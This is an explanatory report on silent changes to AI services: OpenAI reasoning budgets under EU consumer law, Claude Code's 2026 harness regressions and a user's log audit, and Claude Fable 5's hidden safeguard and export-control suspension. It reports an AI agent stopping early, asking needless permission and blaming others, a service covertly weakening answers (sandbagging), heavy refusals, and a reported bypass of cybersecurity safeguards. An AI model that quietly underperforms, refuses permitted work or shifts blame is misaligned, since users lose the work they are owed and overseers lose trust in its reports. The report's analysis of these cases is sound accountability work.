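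Settings around a model can greatly affect its performance. OpenAI reported that changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The harness had been discarding the model's earlier reasoning and cutting off the oldest part of the history. The scores rose when it kept the reasoning and summarized long histories, as Codex does. Different settings changed in July, so this result makes a large effect from that change plausible but doesn't show that there was one.

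OpenAI had a clear motive to use less computation, but some ways of doing so affect users more than others. On 29 July it described cutting the cost of serving its models through better load balancing and low-level code that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten to run faster. If such work goes well, users get the same answers and OpenAI spends less (Anthropic's top-k fault is an example of it going badly). A smaller reasoning budget saves money by having the model do less, so users have a much stronger claim to be told about it.

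In this case, users heard about the change from an engineer's social media account, and one subscriber asked OpenAI to list context-window changes in the Codex changelog instead. OpenAI's May 2025 promise covered updates to the models in ChatGPT. An experiment with a budget in Codex doesn't change a model's weights, so the promise as worded may not cover it, even though it could affect users as much as a model update.

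### What EU law requires when a service changes

In the European Union, Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets conditions for changing a digital service that a consumer receives over a period of time. Member states apply the directive through their own laws. The directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession, including many who provide personal data instead of paying, so it can cover free accounts.

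A provider must always do what is necessary to keep the service up to the required standard. It may go further and modify the service if it meets these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The provider informs the consumer clearly.
4. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the provider also gives reasonable advance notice on a durable medium, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, its timing, and the consumer's right to leave or option to keep the old version.

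A consumer who suffers more than minor harm can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change itself, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the service unchanged at no extra cost.

The third condition is the most relevant to silent changes because it applies even when a change does little or no harm. Unless the April 2025 update counted as maintenance, OpenAI should have told European consumers about it even if it had turned out as subtle as the company expected.

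The conditions give a mixed result when applied to the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI could probably show a reason. Its *Europe Terms of Use* list safety, new technology and changes in "the usual course of developing our Services" among the grounds for a change. If the same wording applied that August, it easily covers replacing an old model with a new one, but it is so broad that almost any change would fit.

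*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of clause in the November 2025 terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT and Claude. All six allowed the provider to change the service without prior notice, and none described the service's features or quality in any detail. Under an older EU directive, a term may be unfair if it lets a supplier alter a service without a valid reason. Pandit and colleagues argue that a reason such as improvement should count as valid only if consumers benefit from the change and are told about it. OpenAI could point to GPT-5's greater ability, but a subscriber could reply that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because some people were worse off without it.

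The August removal looks hardest to defend on notice, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day its replacement arrived. But the directive requires advance notice only for harm that is more than minor. That test is objective and depends on the purpose of the service and what is normal for similar services, so one user's strong preference would not decide the question. A subscriber whose working routine broke has a fair argument, helped by OpenAI's own statement that some users needed more time. Someone who only missed the model's warmth would probably find it harder to persuade a court.

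If the harm was serious enough, a subscriber could have left free of charge until 6 September and received a refund for the unused period. OpenAI normally refuses such refunds after the first 14 days, but its terms also state that they do not restrict statutory rights. GPT-4o's return on 12 August probably ended the right to leave for paying users, because they could use the old model again at no extra cost. Free users would have had to pay for it. The September routing reopened the question even for subscribers, who no longer had GPT-4o for every conversation, although safety is the most convincing reason on OpenAI's list.

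OpenAI handled the February 2026 retirement better, giving a date and an explanation in advance. Its current European terms promise at least 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of changes that "materially adversely impact" the user, which is somewhat better than the blanket finding by Pandit and colleagues suggests. But OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice. It is doubtful that a blog post counts as a durable medium, because the company can edit it, and this one did not mention a right to cancel. Continued access through the API does not satisfy the exception for keeping the old version, since OpenAI charges for the API separately. OpenAI's best defence would be that the newer models did the same work at least as well, so any harm was minor.

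Even a subscriber who won this argument would mainly gain the right to end the contract. Article 19 does not oblige a provider to keep an old model running. Other parts of the directive entitle consumers to repair or a lower price if the service falls below the required standard. They also put the burden of proof on the provider, which helps consumers when only the provider can see the servers. But a consumer would still have to identify the standard, which is difficult when the contract describes no particular quality.

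Programmers who lost context or reasoning in July 2026 may have no claim under the directive, because someone using Codex for paid work is not acting as a consumer. They have to rely on their contracts. In its agreement for business customers, OpenAI promises to email the customer if an update materially reduces a service's functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, with thirty days' written notice. A customer would need a controlled comparison to show that a lower budget behind "max" was a material reduction, and nobody ran one.

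## Claude Code in March and April 2026: changes in the program around the model

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026, mostly from programmers who used Claude Code. The faults of 2025 had been on Anthropic's servers, but these were in the harness, the program around the model. In a postmortem published on 23 April, Anthropic blamed three changes to Claude Code and two related products. Each change affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

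| Change | Began in 2026 | Ended | Models | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March (version 2.1.68) | 7 April for some users, about 22 April for others | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March (2.1.85) | 10 April (2.1.101) | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | No |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April (2.1.111) | 20 April (2.1.116) | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | No |

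### A lower default for reasoning effort

Opus 4.6 launched in February with high effort as its default in Claude Code. Some users complained that it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and long thinking also used up their allowance. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March. (Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, gives the date as 3 March.)

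Anthropic announced this change in its release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, and described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Claude Code also explained the change in a dialog and showed the effort level the first few times it started. Even so, one programmer who replied to bcherny did not know about the new default until the quality of the work "nosedived", and lost about a day repairing the results.

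Anthropic then made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been content with it or may have clicked past the notices. After more complaints, Anthropic decided it had made the wrong tradeoff.

The reversal happened in two stages, although the postmortem gives only one date, 7 April. On that day, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), high effort became the default again for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay through an API key or a cloud platform. Subscribers on the individual Pro and Max plans got it back in version 2.1.117, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, and Anthropic's weekly digest puts that change in the week of 20 April. They therefore had the lower default for about two weeks after 7 April.

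### The caching fault, turn by turn

Claude Code resends the conversation with every request. This normally includes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which gives the model both its past edits and its reasons for them. (A turn begins when the user sends a message, and can include many requests.) To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, the server caches a processed copy and reuses it as long as the new request begins with the same text.

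After a period without use, the server deletes the cached copy and must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's running analysis of the incident, reports that reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, while writing to it costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price. The first message after a long break can therefore cost 12 to 20 times as much to process as it would with the cache intact. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Cherny, in which one message sent after an idle hour in a 900,000-token session could use a significant share of a subscriber's allowance.

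On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this cost. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to apply an API setting once that keeps only the most recent block of reasoning. The cached copy of the conversation was already gone by then, so shortening the conversation would not waste it. But Claude Code kept applying the setting for as long as the program ran.

Suppose a developer spends the morning on auth.ts. In turn 1 the model reasons that the tests fail because logins expire too early. In turn 2 it decides not to touch a shared clock function, because the billing code also uses it. In turn 3 it plans a new test. The developer goes to lunch for 70 minutes and then sends three more messages. If each turn produces one block of reasoning, the model receives these earlier blocks at the start of each turn:

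| Turn | As designed | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (before lunch) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 4 (after lunch) | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 |

(This assumes that blocks 1 and 2 were meant to stay deleted. Anthropic wrote that it would "resume sending full reasoning history", which could also mean that they would come back in turn 5.)

By turn 6 the model still has its commands, edits and test results, but it has lost most of the reasoning behind its work. It might now change the clock function and break the billing code, because it no longer has its reason for leaving that function alone. Users described this kind of forgetfulness, along with repetition and odd choices of tools. If the developer sent a follow-up while the model was still running tools, that started a new turn, and the model lost even its reasoning about its current job.

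The two columns are the same in turn 4. Even without the fault, the change would have made the model lose some of its reasoning after a break, and Anthropic had not told users about that either.

The fault also kept changing the text of the conversation, so requests missed the cache, and a change meant to save tokens ended up using more of them. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

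Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison had eleven open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated internal experiment made the fault hard to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. If that was also true for customers, most command-line users may have avoided the fault, but Anthropic gave no figures. The company took over a week to find the cause. It later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it was also given the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

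### A limit on the length of answers

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, writes more than its predecessor, which according to Anthropic helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. The company therefore added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing.

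During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April. The company didn't name the evaluation or say whether 3% meant percentage points. A company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a drop by chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop. Outsiders could hardly have noticed a drop this small, because detecting it takes thousands of answers from each version.

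Anthropic did not explain why shorter text made the code worse. One plausible reason is that the text between tool calls also works as notes. If the model writes two sentences about why a login test fails, those sentences stay in the conversation and can guide the edit that follows. Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but the older models received it too.

InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found the prompt still included instructions to be brief after the reversal. The phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", are not from the line that Anthropic says it removed, so they don't contradict the company's account. But they do suggest that the prompt still encouraged short answers.

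### An audit of one team's logs

In early April, before Anthropic published its postmortem, Stella Laurenzo posted a detailed complaint in Claude Code's public issue tracker on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her as a senior director at the chip company AMD. Her evidence was an audit of her team's logs from 30 January to 1 April, covering 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The logs came from the engineer Ben Vanik, who had Claude write the report. The full text is available from his account as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

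The simplest measure was how many files Claude read for each edit. A programmer about to change auth.ts would normally read that file, its tests and the code that depends on it. An agent that skips this reading is more likely to break something elsewhere.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
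| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Vanik had also written a script to detect when Claude tried to stop early, asked for needless permission or blamed a failure on someone else. It looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "existing issue", and forced Claude to continue when it found one. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March. According to the report, it had never fired before then.

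Finally, the report estimated how much Claude was thinking, which was difficult because Anthropic had begun to hide the text of the reasoning. In Vanik's logs the text was always present until 4 March, missing from 58% of blocks on 8 March, and missing from all of them from 12 March. Each block still carried a signature, a long string of characters. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the signature is the reasoning in encrypted form and that only Anthropic has the key.

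In the 7,146 blocks that still had text, longer signatures went with longer text (the correlation was 0.971, where 1 is perfect). Vanik's report used this relationship to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. The median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After the text disappeared, the median was about 600.

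### Weak points in the audit

The report's own estimates don't support its headline claim that quality fell as Anthropic hid the reasoning. Nearly all of the estimated decline came in February, while the reasoning text was still visible. The March estimates also assume that signatures kept the same relation to reasoning after Anthropic stopped supplying the text, which nobody outside the company can check. The visible text was probably never the full reasoning, since McCanna found that the API returns only a summary.

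Counting files read per edit doesn't depend on hidden text, because tool calls stayed in the logs. But the good period contains relatively few edits. The report's 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of the total, which implies a total of only about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 from 8 to 23 March. The two periods also involved at least partly different models, because the logs start in January and Opus 4.6 came out in February. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across more projects, so the work had changed too.

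Some of the other figures are worse:

- The report says that requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March while Vanik typed about as many prompts. It lists 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests for February. Since a prompt normally triggers at least one request, most of February's requests are almost certainly missing.
- Vanik added phrases to the script in response to particular incidents, and the report says that he hadn't needed it earlier. The zero before 8 March may simply mean that the script did not exist yet. The totals don't agree either, as the categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.
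- The report suggests that Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy, because after 8 March the best hour of the day had 8.8 times as much thinking as the worst. The best hour contains 13 blocks and the next best contains 50. Without those two hours the ratio is about 2.6, the same as before.

There is still good evidence that Claude worked differently on these projects from mid-February and read less before editing. But the logs don't show how much of the change came from a new model, new settings or a new way of working.

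### Cherny's reply

Cherny replied on GitHub and Hacker News that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and did not affect how much the model thought. He said the change saved time because Anthropic no longer had to generate summaries. Users could restore the summaries with a setting. He added that Claude, in analysing the logs, might have mistaken missing text for a lack of thinking. However, the report's use of the signatures was meant to allow for this, and its estimates are consistent with his claim.

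He pointed to two other changes. One was the lower default, which he stressed that Anthropic had announced. The other was adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to think on each turn. Earlier models had a fixed budget. He then closed the complaint.

Hours later, Cherny added that he had checked session records from another user and confirmed that every request had specified high effort, so the lower default could not be to blame. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off. The user did so and reported similar trouble.

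Users disagreed about how much the hidden text mattered. Some pointed to Anthropic's own research, which had found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, so written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. Others found the text useful because it let them catch a misunderstanding early or notice a missing instruction. Several suspected that Anthropic's real reason for hiding the text was to stop competitors from training on it. On 1 April, about three weeks after the text had vanished from Vanik's logs, Anthropic recorded in the changelog that Claude Code no longer generated the summaries by default.

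### What the postmortem confirmed and what it left open

The postmortem confirmed that the lower default had made Claude Code worse for many people. It also revealed the caching fault, which neither Cherny nor Vanik had mentioned, though it was active when Cherny replied. The dates allow only a partial match between the symptoms in the audit and Anthropic's three causes, although InfoQ wrote that they match closely. Vanik's logs end on 1 April, so they include four weeks of the lower default, one week of the caching fault and none of the length limit. In the last nine days of the logs, he interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls, about twice as often as before, which would fit the caching fault.

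None of the three causes can explain the drop in February, because the number of files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest of them. Adaptive thinking fits that date better, but the postmortem does not mention it. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the caching fault might have looked like a lack of thinking. That fits poorly with Cherny's finding, because he reported turns in which the model produced no new reasoning, whereas the fault deleted old reasoning.

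Vanik also insisted that he had seen the decline with maximum effort and with adaptive thinking off. He believed that Anthropic had secretly cut the model's thinking for subscribers to about a tenth of its earlier level. Nothing in the postmortem supports this, and his own figures show a drop of only about three quarters. Another commenter had used Claude through pi, a separate open-source harness, and noticed a decline there too. A fault in Claude Code couldn't have caused that, but one person's impression is weak evidence against Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected.

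The postmortem also left out a change that affected costs. Sean Swanson, a user who analysed 119,866 API calls, found that from 6 March most of his cached text expired after five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the change was intentional and argued that it made requests cheaper overall. *Thinking Depth Regression* later concluded that the caching fault was the real cause, but that fault began almost three weeks after the change Swanson measured.

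Anthropic's public statements made the dispute worse. According to Fortune (2026), users felt "gaslit" by its response. About a week before the postmortem, Axios asked the company about the complaints (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*). Anthropic had already found and fixed the caching fault by then, but it pointed to a 6 March post by Cherny about changing the effort setting.

### Missing from the changelog

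A developer who writes as arknill published a critique soon after the postmortem, accepting the three causes but objecting that two of them never appeared in the changelog. Arknill searched all 3,285 lines for terms such as "thinking cache" and "length limit" and found no matches.

The new handling of reasoning and the length limit were silent changes, unlike the lower effort default. The changelog entries for versions 2.1.85 and 2.1.111 omit them, though they list dozens of other changes, down to the effect of pressing Ctrl+U. The entry for 2.1.101 lists dozens of repairs but not the one for the caching fault. On 26 March the changelog did announce a message encouraging people who had been away for 75 minutes to clear their conversation. So Anthropic told users that idle sessions were costly, but not that it had started deleting reasoning from them.

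Arknill suspects that Anthropic left the three changes out of the changelog because it expected controversy, and notes that all three would have reduced Anthropic's costs. A more mundane explanation is that the changelog mostly covers features people can see or configure. But it does sometimes include prompt changes, such as better instructions for one of the tools on 1 April.

The cost argument has some support, because Anthropic described the caching change as an efficiency measure and told Fortune that computing power was scarce across the industry. But it had told Axios that the lower effort default was unrelated to a shortage. The caching fault also probably raised costs by causing cache misses, so it makes little sense as a deliberate saving.

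Arknill also goes too far in claiming that users cannot see the system prompt or compare it between versions. The prompt is inside a program on the user's machine, some users had already edited it, and outside projects track its changes. But most people will never look there, and a line in the changelog would have taken Anthropic very little effort.

### What pinning the program would have done

Arknill had stayed on Claude Code 2.1.109 with Opus 4.6 since 15 April, with automatic updates turned off. This pin avoided only the length limit, which lasted four days. By 15 April arknill had already been exposed to the lower default and the caching fault, and version 2.1.109 came after the caching repair. These dates, which are in arknill's own critique, contradict its claim that the postmortem validated the strategy.

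The benefit of a pin depends on which version it preserves. This table shows what a Max subscriber would have got with Opus 4.6 and an untouched effort setting:

| Pinned version | Lower default | Caching fault | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.1.68 | No | No | No |
| 2.1.68 to 2.1.84 | Yes | No | No |
| 2.1.85 to 2.1.100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2.1.101 to 2.1.110 | Yes | No | No |
| 2.1.111 to 2.1.115 | Yes | No | Yes |
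| 2.1.116 | Yes | No | No |
| 2.1.117 or later | No | No | No |

Someone who picked version 2.1.90 to escape the lower default would have kept it and locked in the caching fault as well. On arknill's own version, a Max subscriber would still have medium effort today unless they changed it by hand. (This assumes that the program sets the default, as the postmortem implies. If Anthropic can change it from its servers, a pin offers even less control.)

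Until version 2.1.117 came out in late April, such a subscriber could avoid all three problems only by staying on a version from before 4 March. A version that old lacked the security fixes that Anthropic released on 9 and 10 April. The first of these closed a hole that could let a disguised command run arbitrary code without the user's permission. Updating the program can also override a user's pinned model. Version 2.1.68 removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for people who used Anthropic's own service, and anyone who had pinned either model got Opus 4.6 instead.

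### A long-term support channel

Arknill concedes that pinning shifts the work to users, and wants companies to offer long-term support versions instead, as the makers of Ubuntu and Node.js do. Users could stay on one version for at least twelve months and would receive only security and stability fixes, about once a quarter. The model would stay the same until they chose to switch, and the provider would document every change to the system prompt and support rollbacks.

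This would address the security problem of pinning, but it would cost more than it does for ordinary software, because the provider would have to keep an old model running alongside the old program and adapt each repair to it. Arknill argues that businesses would choose a provider that did this, and also claims, without giving a count, that half of the complaints about Opus 4.7 came from unannounced changes. A supported version can also preserve a bad default. If Anthropic had frozen one in mid-March, its users could have had medium effort as the default for a year, though they would at least have been able to read about it.

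Claude Code already had a more modest option, a "stable" channel. *System requirements*, an archived copy of the setup guide from 10 February, describes it as running about a week behind the newest version and skipping releases with major regressions. People on it would probably have avoided the length limit, which Anthropic withdrew within four days. The caching fault lasted fifteen days and the lower default for weeks, and Anthropic did not recognize either problem in time to skip the affected releases, so both would have reached people on the stable channel too.

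### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April and promised better internal checks. More of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and apply instructions written for one model only to that model. Changes that might make the model less capable would reach users gradually, after a longer trial. These measures address the faults well, especially the length limit, which had passed a narrower set of tests.

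Anthropic opened the X account @ClaudeDevs to explain product decisions to users, and said it would post the same updates on GitHub. It did not promise to list system prompt changes in the changelog, and does not seem to have published an official record of them since.

Claude Code still has no long-term support channel. Its stable channel runs about a week behind the latest release, according to Anthropic's setup guide. In June 2026 Anthropic added settings that let an organization require a minimum and a maximum version of Claude Code, which will not start if its version is outside that range. A company can now test one version and require all its programmers to use it, but it still has to find the faults itself.

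The default effort level has continued to change with each model. Opus 4.8 arrived in Claude Code in May with high effort as the default, according to Anthropic (2026), and Opus 5.5 is back at medium. The workaround Cherny suggested in April is no longer available on Opus 5.5, because Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that adaptive thinking is always on. Users can still raise the effort level, but they can't set a fixed amount of thinking for every turn.

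## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: hidden safeguards and a sudden suspension

Less than seven weeks after its postmortem on Claude Code, Anthropic apologized again, this time for a hidden safeguard it had built deliberately. On 9 June 2026 it released a new model in two forms with the same weights. Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with extra safeguards, one of which weakened certain answers without notifying the user. On 12 June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw both forms.

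### What the system card said at launch

Anthropic described the safeguards in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's testing and risks. If a safety classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the service sent it to Claude Opus 4.8 and showed the user a notice. It did the same with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8.

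Anthropic treated "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. Its examples were the systems for a model's initial training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. For such requests the safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic named three possible methods:

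- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often extra ones, and leaves most of the model as it was.

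Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrongly reported that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* made the same mistake when it described quiet rerouting to a lesser one. The original passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic rewrote the passage on 11 June, which may explain some of the confusion, but the card's changelog records the replacement, and a later section still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". So a developer who checked the model name in each response would have found Fable 5 every time.

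Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. That is rare overall, but it could be common for the people concerned. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken roughly 30% of their answers. (They may well send more than average, which would lower the share.)

### A failed idea or a weakened answer

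Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to implement a new method for splitting a training run across machines. The code works, but training is no faster. The idea may be bad, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, or the safeguard may have weakened the answer. The researcher can't tell which, so they may drop a good idea.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the researcher's ideas are good, that bad ideas always fail, and that Fable 5 at full strength writes successful code for 80% of the good ones. After a failed test, there is about a 17% chance that the idea was good. If the safeguard cuts the model's success rate to 40%, that chance rises to about 38%, and the idea probably deserves another try. With a visible fallback, the researcher would at least know to repeat the test with another tool.

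People the safeguard never affected would have the same doubt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases would do less damage than a hidden one in 0.03%, if the hidden one made users suspicious of 3% of their requests. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and wrote the Interconnects article, said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

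The hidden safeguard was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes its rule against "deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should make clear that it isn't helping fully. Anthropic could answer that these rules cover the model's own choices and that the company had disclosed the policy, but a researcher who received a weakened answer would hardly notice the difference.

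Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Howard expected this to advance the frontier and widen the gap in power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" gave support to people who see AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared the restriction would hinder AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Its stated scope was much narrower, so most medical work was probably safe, but medical researchers could not confirm this because the safeguard was hidden.

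### What independent evaluators could not measure

Even the visible safeguards made Fable 5 hard to test. In Claude Code, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log entry that evaluators had to search for. Through the API, a flagged request produced a refusal. An evaluator could count the refusal as a failure, which measures the service without a fallback, or send the request to Opus 4.8, which gives a combined score for two models.

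The choice of scoring method could greatly affect a model's result. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when fallback answers were included, but 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. So Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, by contrast, the two methods differed by less than a quarter of a point.

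Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests, because Anthropic required all prompts to be kept for 30 days and the foundation would not expose its private questions.

The natural comparison was Mythos 5, which has the same weights, but evaluators had no public access to it. Anthropic published some comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. About a fifth of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 80%.

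Evaluators could count refusals and fallbacks, but not how often the hidden safeguard took effect. A poor result in a test of AI engineering during those first days might therefore have reflected either the model's limits or Anthropic's intervention.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard, and why it stopped

Anthropic said it added the restriction because recent models could speed up AI development. It worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that would not stop people willing to break the terms. A spokesperson also told Fortune that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries optimize theirs.

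Anthropic's stated reasons for secrecy were more practical. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, and making them robust takes time. According to Anthropic, hidden safeguards can have a narrower target, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

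This is because someone who wants forbidden help could submit the same request in twenty wordings, and notices on seventeen would reveal which three got through. To withstand this, a visible classifier has to block a wide margin of similar requests, most of them harmless. Without notices, the person has to judge each answer by its quality, which is slow and uncertain. Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning and thought that, judging by the answers alone, the hidden version was the gentlest that met Anthropic's requirements. He still considered it unacceptable because it depended on a level of trust that Anthropic didn't have.

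On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week, and that API users would get a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Since Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, the hidden version was probably in use for no more than three days.

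### The export-control order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for every customer that evening. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

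The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers about a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and objected to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's handling of the problem, which had damaged the government's trust.

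*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The outcome doesn't show who was right. The government might have lifted the order because the danger had been small or because the new classifier dealt with it.

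The hidden safeguard and the suspension caused different problems for customers. The safeguard put them at risk of changed behaviour, since Fable 5 kept answering and they couldn't know whether the answers were worse. The suspension cut off their access, which everyone noticed immediately.

Protecting against one of these risks can increase the other. A company whose software automatically switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 could have kept working through the suspension, but with a model that behaves differently. A company whose software accepted only Fable 5's model ID would have avoided the substitute but received no responses for eighteen days. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether they needed to validate a replacement before moving work to it, and to record when access ended and which model took over.

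A promise from Anthropic to keep Fable 5 running would not have helped either, because the order overrode the company's wishes. Only a copy of the weights on the customer's own hardware would have been beyond Anthropic's power to shut down, and Anthropic doesn't release its weights.

### Labelled fallbacks and later updates

Fable 5 returned under the same name but with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A developer fixing login code in July might therefore have been switched to Opus 4.8 for requests that Fable 5 would have handled in June.

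The service later became more permissive in biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still triggered the classifier.

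| Area | Flagged requests at launch | Flagged requests in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
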